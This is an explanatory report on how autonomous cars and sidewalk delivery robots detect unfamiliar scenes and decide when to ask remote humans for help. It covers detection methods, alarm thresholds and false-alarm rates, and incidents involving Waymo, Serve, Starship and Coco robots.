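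An unknown object is one the software has no category for, such as part of a fairground ride lying in the road. A remote agent can usually tell what it is, or at least whether the car should avoid it.

A familiar object can also appear in an unusual role. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) gives the examples of a full moon mistaken for a traffic light, traffic lights carried on a lorry, and a stop sign on a billboard. Software may correctly recognise the lights on the lorry but wrongly stop for them. Its confidence can be high because the object is clearly visible. A person can often recognise the object's role at a glance.

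A sensor fault, such as mud on a camera, can produce bad data even when the scene is ordinary. A remote agent who sees the same muddy picture can add little, so the car has to rely on its other sensors or stop.

A scene may also lie outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to drive, even if it looks familiar. For example, California's freeways have been off limits to Waymo's driverless cars since November 2026, although the software had plenty of experience with them. A map boundary or a weather check detects these scenes more reliably than an anomaly detector, and an agent is not normally authorized to waive the limit.

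### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Software can be uncertain for two reasons. Sometimes the data are too noisy to settle a question, as when fog blurs a distant traffic light. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, as when the image is sharp but shows something the software has never learned to recognize.

Remote assistance is more useful when a scene is unfamiliar to the software than when the image is unclear. A remote agent may be no better than the software at reading a blurred traffic light, but may know that lorries sometimes carry traffic lights, which the software has not learned.

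Sinha and colleagues distinguish a change in conditions, such as flying a delivery drone at night after training it on daytime images, from rare scenes that the training data barely covered. A robotaxi can therefore encounter an unfamiliar scene on a street it has driven many times, even if conditions have not changed since its training.

### How software measures unfamiliarity

The cheapest signal is a classifier's own confidence. The classifier gives each category i a raw score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

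p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The detector raises an alarm if no known category gets a high enough probability. But the probabilities must add up to 100%, so software with categories only for cars, cyclists and cones has to divide the full 100% among them, even if the object is a piano. Sinha and colleagues warn that such software often assigns a high probability to a wrong category when the data is unfamiliar.

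The energy score uses the raw scores directly. Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Energy-based out-of-distribution detection*, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, cites among other detection methods. In its simplest form, the score is:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose one object gets raw scores of 10, 2 and 1, and another gets 3, −5 and −6. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the classifier's confidence is 99.95% for both. The energy is about −10 for the first object and −3 for the second. Familiar objects tend to have lower energy, so the second object is more likely to be unfamiliar. The method fails if an unfamiliar object gets a high raw score, which a clearly printed stop sign on a billboard probably would.

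Another approach measures distance in feature space. A neural network turns each scene into a list of numbers, called features, and the detector compares the new list with lists stored from ordinary drives. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new list, μ is the average list for ordinary scenes, and S describes how the features normally vary. A difference of 2 matters much less in a feature that usually varies by 5 than in one that usually varies by 0.1.

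An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Their disagreement can separate the two kinds of doubt:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when the chances are even. If six networks each give a 50% chance that a light is red, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, which points to noisy data. If three networks give 99% and three give 1%, the average is still 50%, but each network's answer is nearly certain, so the disagreement is about 0.92 bits, which points to missing knowledge. The drawback is having to run six networks. A less demanding method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

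Reconstruction error is the squared difference, ‖x − x̂‖², between an image and the copy a network makes by compressing and then rebuilding it. Engineers train the network on ordinary scenes, so it should rebuild strange ones badly. But a busy, ordinary street may score higher than a smooth stretch of wet concrete because it is harder to rebuild. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a simulated warning system for pilots performed poorly when the researchers replaced its prediction model with a standard method designed for reconstruction.

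Any of these scores can miss a lorry carrying traffic lights, because lorries and traffic lights are both familiar. A score can catch the unusual combination only if its features represent how the two go together. This is one reason researchers turned to language models.

### A fast alarm and a slower second opinion

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a detector in two stages. The first stage lists the objects in view, such as "traffic light on a truck", and a language model turns the list into features e. The detector then looks for the most similar stored scene e_i:

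s = −max_i (e_i · e) / (|e_i| |e|)

A score of −1 means that the new scene matches a stored scene perfectly, and higher scores mean that it is less familiar. The alarm threshold is the score that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below. To set it, the researchers compare each stored scene only with the others, since it would match itself perfectly.

Researchers tested the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, on scenes based on real failures such as the billboard stop sign. With features from Mistral, a mid-sized language model, it caught 95% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 5% of the ordinary scenes. A Mahalanobis detector caught 40% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 13% of the ordinary scenes. In separate tests on written scene descriptions, the choice of distance formula made little difference, so the quality of the features probably matters more.

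The 95% result somewhat overstates the system's performance, because the researchers gave the language model a correct list of objects. Their real object detector sometimes described ordinary stop signs in the simulator as images of stop signs. A version that worked directly from the camera image, without a list, caught 86% at the same 5% false alarm rate.

In the second stage, a larger language model decides whether the anomaly matters. In one test on a real drone, the first stage flagged a keyboard on the ground, and the larger model correctly had the drone land as planned. The first stage can run 20 times a second on the drone's computer, but GPT-4, accessed over the internet, took an average of 19 seconds to reason through a scene.

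The controller therefore keeps several escape routes open while it waits. In 500 simulated drone flights, it always reached the refuge that the language model chose. A controller that ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that planned an escape only after detecting the danger succeeded 15% of the time.

A robotaxi could use the same design with a remote agent in place of the larger language model, but its controller would need a figure for the longest time an agent can take to answer.

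Language models also rate unusual scenes inconsistently. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), four models rated the same driving scene, and their confidence that it was anomalous was 5%, 6%, 10% and 90%. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal on the grounds that it was a useful safety reminder. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test the exact model and instructions it used.

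### Setting the threshold

The 95% threshold limits false alarms on ordinary scenes but does not limit missed anomalies. Conformal prediction, which Ren and colleagues used for robots that ask for help, can put a statistical limit on either error. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful robot runs to limit false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use unsafe situations to limit misses. In their driver-warning example, the method works roughly as follows:

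1. Engineers collect situations that turned out to be unsafe because another car came too close.
2. For each one, they record how close the software had predicted the other car would come.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate, such as 5%.
4. They set the warning distance high enough to cover the required share of those situations.

With 99 unsafe situations, the engineers would sort the predicted distances from shortest to longest and use the 95th as the threshold. The car would then warn whenever it predicts a distance at or below that threshold. A new unsafe situation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of missing it is at most 5%.

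As with the robots, poor predictions cause extra alarms but don't push the miss rate above the chosen limit, and a stricter limit needs more examples. In the flight-testing paper, the researchers trained each warning system on 50 unsafe simulated flights and tested it on 500 flights. The miss rate stayed below the limit.

The guarantee again depends on new situations resembling the old ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two versions of the method designed for conditions that change. The robust version assumes the change stays within a fixed statistical distance. The adaptive version handles any change, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

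Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers each situation separately, so misses may still come in clusters, which is a problem for fleets. They found little sign of clustering in two driving datasets. But in 2026, several Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day, and an average miss rate would not reveal such a cluster.

### Checking the plan instead of the scene

How unusual a scene is does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is, so some researchers try to predict the software's errors directly.

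*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal features to detect scenes the system has not been prepared for. The first test used LaneSegNet, which draws a lane map from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if its predicted lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The monitors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

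Monitors that measured how unusual the internal features were reached 0.73 at best. A monitor that learned from examples of failure, using the same kinds of features, reached 0.78, and one that used only the finished lane map reached 0.83. The pattern was similar for VAD, a system that plans the car's path: a monitor using its internal planning features reached 0.87, and one using the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command reached 0.92. Adding the internal features to the outputs did not clearly improve the results in either test.

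The VAD comparison is partly circular because the researchers used the planned path both to define failure and to predict it. They repeated the test with other failures, such as touching the edge of the road, and adding internal features still gave no clear improvement. A company could therefore start with a simple output monitor before building one that depends on the network's internals, which change whenever engineers retrain it.

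In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision. They counted coming within a metre of another road user as a collision. On recorded drives, their best monitor had an AUROC of about 0.90 with each of four planning systems. For one of these systems, a score based on an ensemble of five planners had an AUROC of 0.82, and one based on Monte Carlo dropout had 0.64. Dropout mainly measured how much the planned path varied, which is a poor indicator of whether another car is in the way.

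The monitors were then tested in 1,000 simulated emergencies, in which they could trigger the brakes. Without a monitor, the car collided in 64% of them. The best monitor reduced this to 24%, and a much simpler rule, which braked if the planned path overlapped another vehicle's predicted path, reduced it to 33%. The simple rule did nearly as well as the best monitor when the danger was stationary or came from the side, but it barely helped with vehicles approaching head-on.

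These monitors partly depend on the planner detecting the other road user. The planners had failed to detect the object in 11–21% of the recorded collisions. At a fixed false-alarm rate, one of the new monitors caught fewer of these collisions than of the others.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the car's action suits the scene. For example, the car should drive past a stop sign pictured on a billboard but should not drive over a fire hose full of water. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, receives a short clip that ends before the car's decisive action. It outputs whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and the monitor compares this with what the car did.

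On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% when the same model simply judged the whole video. It also raised false alarms on 12% of the correct actions, up from 7%. In a closely related run, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to an unusual hazard, which are the more dangerous kind of mistake.

The monitor also took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. In that time, a car at 25 mph would travel about a third of a mile. As it stands, this method could help a company search its recordings for bad decisions, but it could not warn a car before it makes one.

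### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 1% of normal scenes. In a million scenes, it catches 99 of the 100 anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal scenes. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of scenes that are anomalous, r the share of anomalies caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

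share of alarms that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When anomalies are very rare (π is tiny), the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. Catching every anomaly instead of 99% of them would hardly change that share. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Published detectors are further from this goal than the hypothetical one. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) presents a detector for use across a fleet. The detector caught 23.4% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate and 52.9% at a 5% rate. The table shows the formula's results for several detectors, again assuming 1 scene in 10,000 is anomalous.

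| Detector | Anomalies caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 99% | 1% | 0.98% |
| Fleet detector, strict setting | 23.4% | 1% | 0.23% |
| Fleet detector, looser setting | 52.9% | 5% | 0.11% |
| Sinha and colleagues, with Mistral | 95% | 5% | 0.19% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77% | 12% | 0.06% |

In the table, the fleet detector at its strict setting misses three-quarters of the anomalies, but a higher share of its alarms would be correct than with the detector using Mistral. The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because the researchers tested them on different data and defined anomalies differently.

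A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Under the cost rule, a 1% chance of a serious error can justify a request if the car keeps driving while it waits. The number of requests is a bigger problem. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars in February 2026 met a new scene every ten seconds, the fleet would meet about a million an hour. The invented detector would then send each of the 70 agents on duty an alarm roughly every 25 seconds, and about 99 in 100 would be false. Agents might soon start dismissing alarms without looking closely, including the rare correct ones.

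Driving tests are rarely long enough to show how well a monitor works at an acceptable false-alarm rate. When Xiong and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor caught between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71–84%. They could not test a rate of one an hour because they had only 50 minutes of driving. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control passes between a driver and a driver-assistance system, reports results at one false alarm an hour. Its models predicted between 0% and 28% of handovers, depending on the model and task.

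### Reducing false alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for an alarm to persist. In *LSRE* (2025), a detector raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames during 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator. Adding a filter that smooths out brief changes reduced this to 0.98%. The filter works best against errors that flicker on and off. It can't remove a steady mistake, such as taking a billboard for a real sign, and waiting uses up time the car may need.

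A second check can also reduce false alarms. In the 2024 anomaly-detection paper, the best language model, GPT-4 reasoning step by step, sorted anomalies from an air-taxi test into dangerous and harmless. It called for action on 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. If a second check did equally well on the million scenes, it would keep about 88 of the 99 correct alarms and 1,000 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 8% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

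The most promising remedy is to act only on anomalies that would change the plan. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that engineers should judge whether the whole system can cope, instead of looking for unusual data in each component. A person in a dinosaur costume on the pavement is unusual, but the car should give them the same space as any other pedestrian, so it has no need to call remote assistance.

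The software could test whether a request is worthwhile by planning once for each plausible reading of the scene. If the lights on the lorry are real traffic lights, the car should stop, and if they are cargo, it should keep following the lorry. These plans differ, so the car should request help. If 19 in 20 of the false alarms left after the second check would not change the plan, dropping them would leave about 50 false alarms alongside the 88 correct ones, so nearly two-thirds of the alarms would be right.

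That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the checks make independent mistakes and that every correct alarm would change the plan. The method also fails if the software doesn't consider the correct interpretation of the scene. For example, if the software treated wet concrete only as ordinary road, all its plans would agree and the car would drive into the concrete.

A company can also use detectors mainly in places where anomalies are common. If 1 scene in 100 near roadworks is anomalous, half of the hypothetical detector's alarms there would be correct. Zoox's patents describe a similar idea, in which a car requests assistance more readily near schools and railway crossings.

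Finally, a company can make the car's first response to an alarm mild. Easing off the accelerator for two seconds loses little if the alarm is false, and it gives the system time for a second check. A more disruptive response requires a much better detector. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated when acting on alarms is worthwhile for robots that handle objects. In one test, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%. The target was 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

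### From an alarm to a request

A few research systems connect anomaly detection to a remote operator. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle with two onboard monitors, one for how its functions behave and one for unfamiliar scenes. A control centre oversees the fleet. If either monitor detects a problem, the vehicle can limit what it does. In more serious cases, the operator can drive it remotely or send someone to it. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies a similar idea to ferries. In its user test, an alarm brings up the affected ferry on the operator's screen. The ferry has already begun to avoid the hazard when the operator takes control and steers towards the nearest dock.

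Both designs let the operator take over the controls, which six of the seven companies told Markey their staff do not do. A robotaxi would normally have to send the remote agent a question instead of an alarm. An anomaly score alone is a poor question because it shows that something is unusual but not what, so the agent has to search the whole scene while the car waits. The agent could answer much more quickly if the request marked the lorry and included the question "Are these traffic lights cargo?"

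Waymo has described two pieces of onboard software that do part of this work. One is a separate validation layer, described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), that checks the paths its driving model proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks every path against traffic laws and physical limits, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path risks a collision. Like the monitors that Xiong and colleagues tested, it checks the planner's output.

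Waymo also uses a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes and pass hints to the driving software. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route or turn round. Waymo says such models are too slow to control the car directly, so faster software does the immediate driving.

Waymo doesn't disclose in either post how often these systems raise false alarms or miss problems, or whether either system can trigger a request for remote assistance. It also doesn't mention energy scores, ensembles or conformal thresholds. Zoox's patents describe confidence thresholds, but that isn't evidence that its robotaxis use them.

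In the August 2026 post, Waymo uses a police officer directing traffic by hand as its example of a scene where the vision-language model helps. Three months later, the company recalled its fleet because of how its cars responded to officers' hand signals. The recall doesn't show whether the model misread the signals, whether the driving software ignored a correct hint, or whether the cars had requested help.

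## Sidewalk delivery robots at crossings and blocked paths

When a delivery robot's software is unsure what to do, the robot can usually stop, because it carries no passengers and moves slowly. According to Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, the company's robots weigh about 80 pounds without cargo and travel at roughly 4 mph. At that speed, an empty robot has slightly less kinetic energy than a walking adult. In the cost rule's terms, neither waiting nor making a mistake does much harm for most of the trip.

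Stopping can be dangerous on a road or railway, where a much heavier vehicle may hit the robot. On a narrow pavement or kerb ramp, a stopped robot may leave a wheelchair user with no way past. Low speed is also becoming less of a safeguard. Serve Robotics says in its annual report for 2025 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its newest robots can reach 11 mph. A robot has about seven and a half times as much kinetic energy at that speed as at 4 mph. Serve had roughly 2,050 robots in 44 US cities at the end of March 2026, according to Kataria (2026), in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*.

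A company can have its robots call a human at every crossing of a certain kind, regardless of the software's confidence. It can also have them call when that confidence is low because of something along the way, such as a fallen tree blocking the path.

### Triggers set by place

When a robot requests help at set places, it only needs its location to trigger the request, and the company can decide in advance how early the robot should send it. At 4 mph, a request sent 30 metres before the kerb gives a remote operator about 17 seconds to connect and look around.

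Road crossings are the obvious place for such a rule. Starship's robots can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, according to the company's *Robots and road users* (2022). A car at 30 mph covers that distance in 6.7 seconds, and a robot at 4 mph takes about 5.6 seconds to cross a 10-metre road, so the robot gets across with about a second to spare. A car at 40 mph would arrive after 5 seconds, while the robot was still in the road. A robot that detects no traffic may therefore be unable to cross safely unless drivers slow down. To avoid this, a company can send its robots to crossings with traffic lights and leave fast roads out of its maps.

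Starship's robots make around 150,000 crossings a day, according to Starship Technologies' *7 million deliveries and counting*. If a person spent 30 seconds attending to each one, the company would need 1,250 hours of work a day, or about 156 eight-hour shifts. It therefore has a strong incentive to let the software handle as many crossings as it can.

### Who decides at a crossing

Serve has given the clearest account of its rules. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022) reported that the company's policy required a human operator to monitor and assist the robot at every intersection. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said the robots typically drove themselves except at intersections and blockades.

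The company's annual report for 2025 is vaguer, saying that supervisors watch the fleet over video and can assist "when necessary, such as at intersection crossings". This leaves unclear whether supervisors still attend every crossing or Serve now lets its robots make some crossings alone. The report also says that one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. That would be possible even if supervisors still attend every crossing, because a robot can wait safely at the kerb while its supervisor helps another one across.

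Serve's supervisors seem to have more direct control than Waymo's agents. The company buys "remote piloting services" from outside vendors, some with centres abroad. Its robots also have an automatic brake that overrides supervisors' commands that risk a collision. Supervisors who can send such commands probably drive the robots remotely at least some of the time.

In January 2018, Starship's robots could cross a road independently only 50% of the time, and the company employed 100 operators to control them remotely, MIT Technology Review (2018) reported from a talk by Starship's Kristjan Korjus. Starship now says that nobody controls its robots remotely and that it has operated at Level 4 since 2018. Both accounts can be true if Starship reached Level 4 later that year.

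Starship uses location mainly to limit where its robots may cross. The company maps crossing points before it starts operating in an area, and its robots cross only there. According to Starship Technologies' *How do Starship robots cross roads?*, they follow traffic lights, and "if in doubt, the robot will not cross". The company doesn't explain there whether the robot then waits for a gap, tries another crossing or requests help.

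Starship has also described its remote assistants' role in different ways. On an undated page that cites over 4 million deliveries, it says a remote assistant constantly monitors the robots. On the page with the 7 million figure, it says assistants are "on standby" in case a robot needs them. Starship may have reduced its monitoring between the two pages, or it may be using "monitored" loosely.

Coco has disclosed less about crossings. In a statement to People magazine, quoted in Briefly's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*, the company said its robots "are monitored in real time by human safety pilots". The word "pilots" suggests that they can steer, but the statement doesn't establish whether they steer at every crossing, approve each one or only watch. A lawsuit filed in Chicago in October 2026 alleges that an operator watched live video of a Coco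 delivery, according to Cotidianul's *Roboții care livrează mâncare, în fața instanței. Date biometrice, strânse fără permisiune*. That would fit Coco's statement, though the suit is about biometric privacy and Coco calls it unfounded.

### Triggers set by doubt

Under Serve's 2022 policy, a human operator also took control if a robot could not find a way round an obstacle, such as a construction zone or a fallen tree, within 30 seconds. Google's patent uses an eight-second timer for a car stopped behind another vehicle, but a longer wait makes sense for a robot on a pavement. Serve may have changed its time limit since.

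The same timer could help a robot that freezes in front of something strange. According to Serve co-founder MJ Burk Chun, quoted in Fortune (2025), a robot in Los Angeles froze when it met a pet baby goat.

The companies have disclosed little about other likely causes of uncertainty. A company can usually identify kerbs without ramps when it maps an area. Snow is harder to plan for because it can bury a ramp that the map correctly shows. Serve says its current robots can operate in rain and snow but that severe weather may exceed their limits.

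A robot that loses track of its position should call for help quickly, because the triggers that call an operator at places such as crossings depend on an accurate position. If its estimate is off by 10 metres, it may roll into a road without detecting that it has reached a crossing. A motion sensor can detect when someone has lifted the robot or tipped it over. A remote operator can confirm this on camera but can't set the robot upright, so the useful response is to send someone. Serve already sends staff to robots that are damaged or too low on battery to get home.

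### Blocking the pavement

On a narrow pavement, even a short wait for advice can be a problem. If a robot stops on a kerb ramp and waits 30 seconds before it requests help, a wheelchair user coming off the crossing may have to spend that time in the road. Starship says on its website that its robots reverse and move out of the way when there isn't room to pass. If the way back is clear, the robot should leave the ramp first and then ask for help.

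Serve warns investors in its annual report that robots blocking paths or kerb ramps could lead to claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act. It also says that incidents involving disabled people have led some jurisdictions to ban or restrict delivery robots.

On September 12, 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood collided with a mobility scooter used by Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy. Chaney filmed the robot repeatedly swerving into his path and then braking suddenly, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Serve said the robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way", in a statement quoted in Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025).

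Serve blamed the stop on the software that predicts what pedestrians will do, according to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*. If so, the robot was driving itself. It also stopped to be safe, which was the wrong thing to do on a pavement with someone close behind. A remote operator could hardly have helped once the robot had begun to brake, but its repeated swerving before that was a visible sign of trouble. A robot could count how often it changes direction around one person and then pull over to let the person past.

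Robots can also block a pavement together. On August 31, 2026, several Coco robots bunched up on a Chicago pavement as they left their station for the day. Coco said a "deployment error" had made them all reroute at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). If each robot saw only a few slow obstacles ahead, it may have had no reason to request help. Software that tracks the whole fleet could detect such a cluster much sooner.

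### What 99% autonomy could mean

Starship says it operates at "over 99% autonomy" but does not define the percentage alongside the claim. Electro Optics, a trade magazine, printed the claim in nearly the same words, so its article is not independent confirmation.

The definition makes a large difference. Suppose a robot makes a 2-kilometre delivery in 30 minutes and crosses ten roads, each 10 metres wide. A human steers it across one of them, which takes 18 seconds, including the time to check the traffic.

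| What the company counts | Share without human steering |
|---|---|
| Distance | 99.5% |
| Time | 99% |
| Crossings | 90% |
| Deliveries | 0% |

If the human watched all ten crossings but never steered, all four figures would be 100%, even though the robot had needed somebody's attention ten times. A company could also count only the time when no human was connected, which would give a lower figure.

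This makes Starship's progress since 2018 hard to measure. The old 50% figure was a share of crossings. In the hypothetical delivery, a robot that needed a human to steer at half its crossings would still be 97.5% autonomous by distance. The rise from 50% to over 99% could therefore reflect a great improvement, or partly a change in what is being measured. If the new figure also refers to crossings, humans help at fewer than 1,500 of the 150,000 daily crossings.

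Starship says "some robots" now make several deliveries in a row with complete autonomy, which implies that others still need help at some point. The company does not give the share of deliveries that need help.

Serve says its robots are Level 4, meaning that they can operate "without humans in the loop for periods of time" in their intended environments. By that description, a robot that drives itself along each block and hands over to a human at each corner counts as Level 4. SAE's definition may allow this too, because the set conditions for a Level 4 system could exclude crossings. The label is therefore a poor indicator of how often a Serve robot needs a person.

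### Errors with a human involved

On September 13, 2022, a Serve robot rolled under police tape and through a crime scene near Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, where police were responding to a suspected shooting. Serve told TechCrunch that a remote operator had made the decision. The operator had taken over at the intersection, as company policy required, and paused at the tape. The operator went ahead after bystanders lifted the tape and appeared to wave the robot through.

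Kashani said that "the robot did the right thing; it stopped", and concluded that people make many mistakes and that the company should rely more on AI. But in TechCrunch's account, the operator was already in control when the robot paused. William Gude, who filmed the robot, told Gizmodo that it kept trying to get around the tape until somebody lifted it. Only Serve's logs could show what the robot and the operator each did before the tape was lifted.

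Serve's claim that a human chose to cross is still believable because it matches the policy and the company admitted a breach of procedure. However, a company that sells autonomy also benefits from attributing the decision to a human. Automatic braking would not have helped, since lifting the tape cleared the path. The operator needed to know that bystanders can't authorize a robot to enter a police scene. Serve said it would work on training and on rules for when someone waves a robot through a barricade. It also suggested using live police information to help robots avoid such places.

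A human was also remotely supervising the Serve robot that collided with a Waymo car in West Hollywood on December 27, 2024, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The article reports that remote supervision was standard at intersections. Video shows the robot crossing a street at night and trying to get onto the sidewalk. The Waymo car, which was turning right, braked hard but hit the robot at 4 mph. Neither was damaged.

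Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, almost certainly about the same collision, adds that the delivery robot was facing a steady red hand, the signal not to cross. Serve says it programs its robots to cross only on a "walk" signal. The robot may have set off in time and then got stuck at the far kerb, or it may have started late. It isn't known whether the supervisor was steering, had approved the crossing or was only watching. In either case, the robot was on the road after the signal changed, despite human supervision at the crossing.

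### Errors the software did not notice

In the most serious recent case, a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light at about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an online collection of AI incidents.

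Starship attributed the mistake to the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. This suggests the software misread the light and decided to cross, though it is unclear whether a human was involved. Starship's rule against crossing when in doubt does not help if the software misreads a signal with high confidence. A rule requiring a remote human to check crossings at that junction would have provided a second opinion, but the same camera picture might have confused the human too. After the collision, Starship in effect imposed a location-based restriction by routing its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

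The injuries in Tallinn also show that a robot's weight and speed are a poor guide to how much harm an error can cause. The people who fell were inside a bus whose driver braked to avoid the small robot.

Glass can cause the same kind of failure on the pavement. On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the side panel of a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a Coco robot broke another, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* page attributes the first crash to a failure to detect the glass. Clean glass is harder for a robot to detect than a dirty surface, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. If the sensors show an open path, the software has no sign of a problem. Marking every shelter on the map as an obstacle would be a simple precaution.

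Neither company has said whether a human was in control. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, Serve said its local team cleaned up "as soon as we learned about the incident", which suggests that nobody was watching the robot closely when it hit the glass. Serve's Dan Blackman said in CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* that the robots could already detect inanimate objects and that the company had taken "the appropriate steps", but he gave no technical details.

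Chicago's robot programme is a pilot to assess the benefits and risks, and it will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The city could learn a lot by requiring the companies to report, for every collision, whether a human was steering, watching or not connected, and whether the robot had asked for help.

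### Stuck on the railway

At about 8 p.m. on January 15, 2026, a passenger train destroyed a Coco robot on a level crossing in Miami. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been stuck on the tracks for roughly 15 minutes. He also said an Uber Eats driver had contacted Coco to report the robot's location, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. Nobody was hurt. Coco said the robot had suffered a "rare hardware failure" and was not making a delivery at the time, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026).

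The place and date are fairly certain because they also appear in a letter from Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, asking the NTSB for information about the collision. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) reports a very similar event in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, but January 15 was a Thursday. The station may have misreported the place and day of the Miami collision, or a train may have hit a second robot the next day.

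If Coco's explanation is correct, neither the software nor a safety pilot could have driven the robot off the tracks. The failure may even have locked its wheels. Serve's robots, for example, have mechanical brakes that stop them if the power or the computer fails. Such brakes are sensible on a pavement but would hold a robot in place on a railway.

Remote staff could still have helped. A robot that stops on railway tracks should alert a person within seconds, without waiting for the usual timeout, and a company that monitors its robots in real time should notice one stopped there even if it sends no alert. Coco said its robots crossed those tracks several times a day, so it knew the location well enough to set a special rule for it. The company has not disclosed whether this robot sent an alert or whether its staff knew about the problem before the Uber Eats driver got in touch.

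The person who receives such an alert needs to contact the railway as well as send a crew. US level crossings have a sign with an emergency number for reporting a blocked track. Fifteen minutes may well have been enough to stop the train. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Coco called that number.

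## Requests from passengers, bystanders and first responders

An Uber Eats driver contacted Coco about its robot on railway tracks in Miami and may have been the first to alert the company. Riders, passers-by and emergency crews also report problems with robotaxis. Sometimes the car has missed the problem and sometimes it requested help minutes earlier, but the person reporting it usually can't tell which.

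### How people reach the company

Waymo riders can press a Support button on the passenger screen or in the phone app, according to a 2024 copy of Waymo's help page. The app also has a 911 button, which urgently notifies Support so that staff may call into the car. Zoox riders can press an "emergency call" button above their seats, on the screen or in the app, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Tesla riders can also request help.

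Some of these calls have nothing to do with driving. Sarah Vasile, a frequent rider in Los Angeles, pressed the button because she had stepped in dog mess just before her Waymo arrived. Staff thanked her and said the car would go to its depot after her trip.

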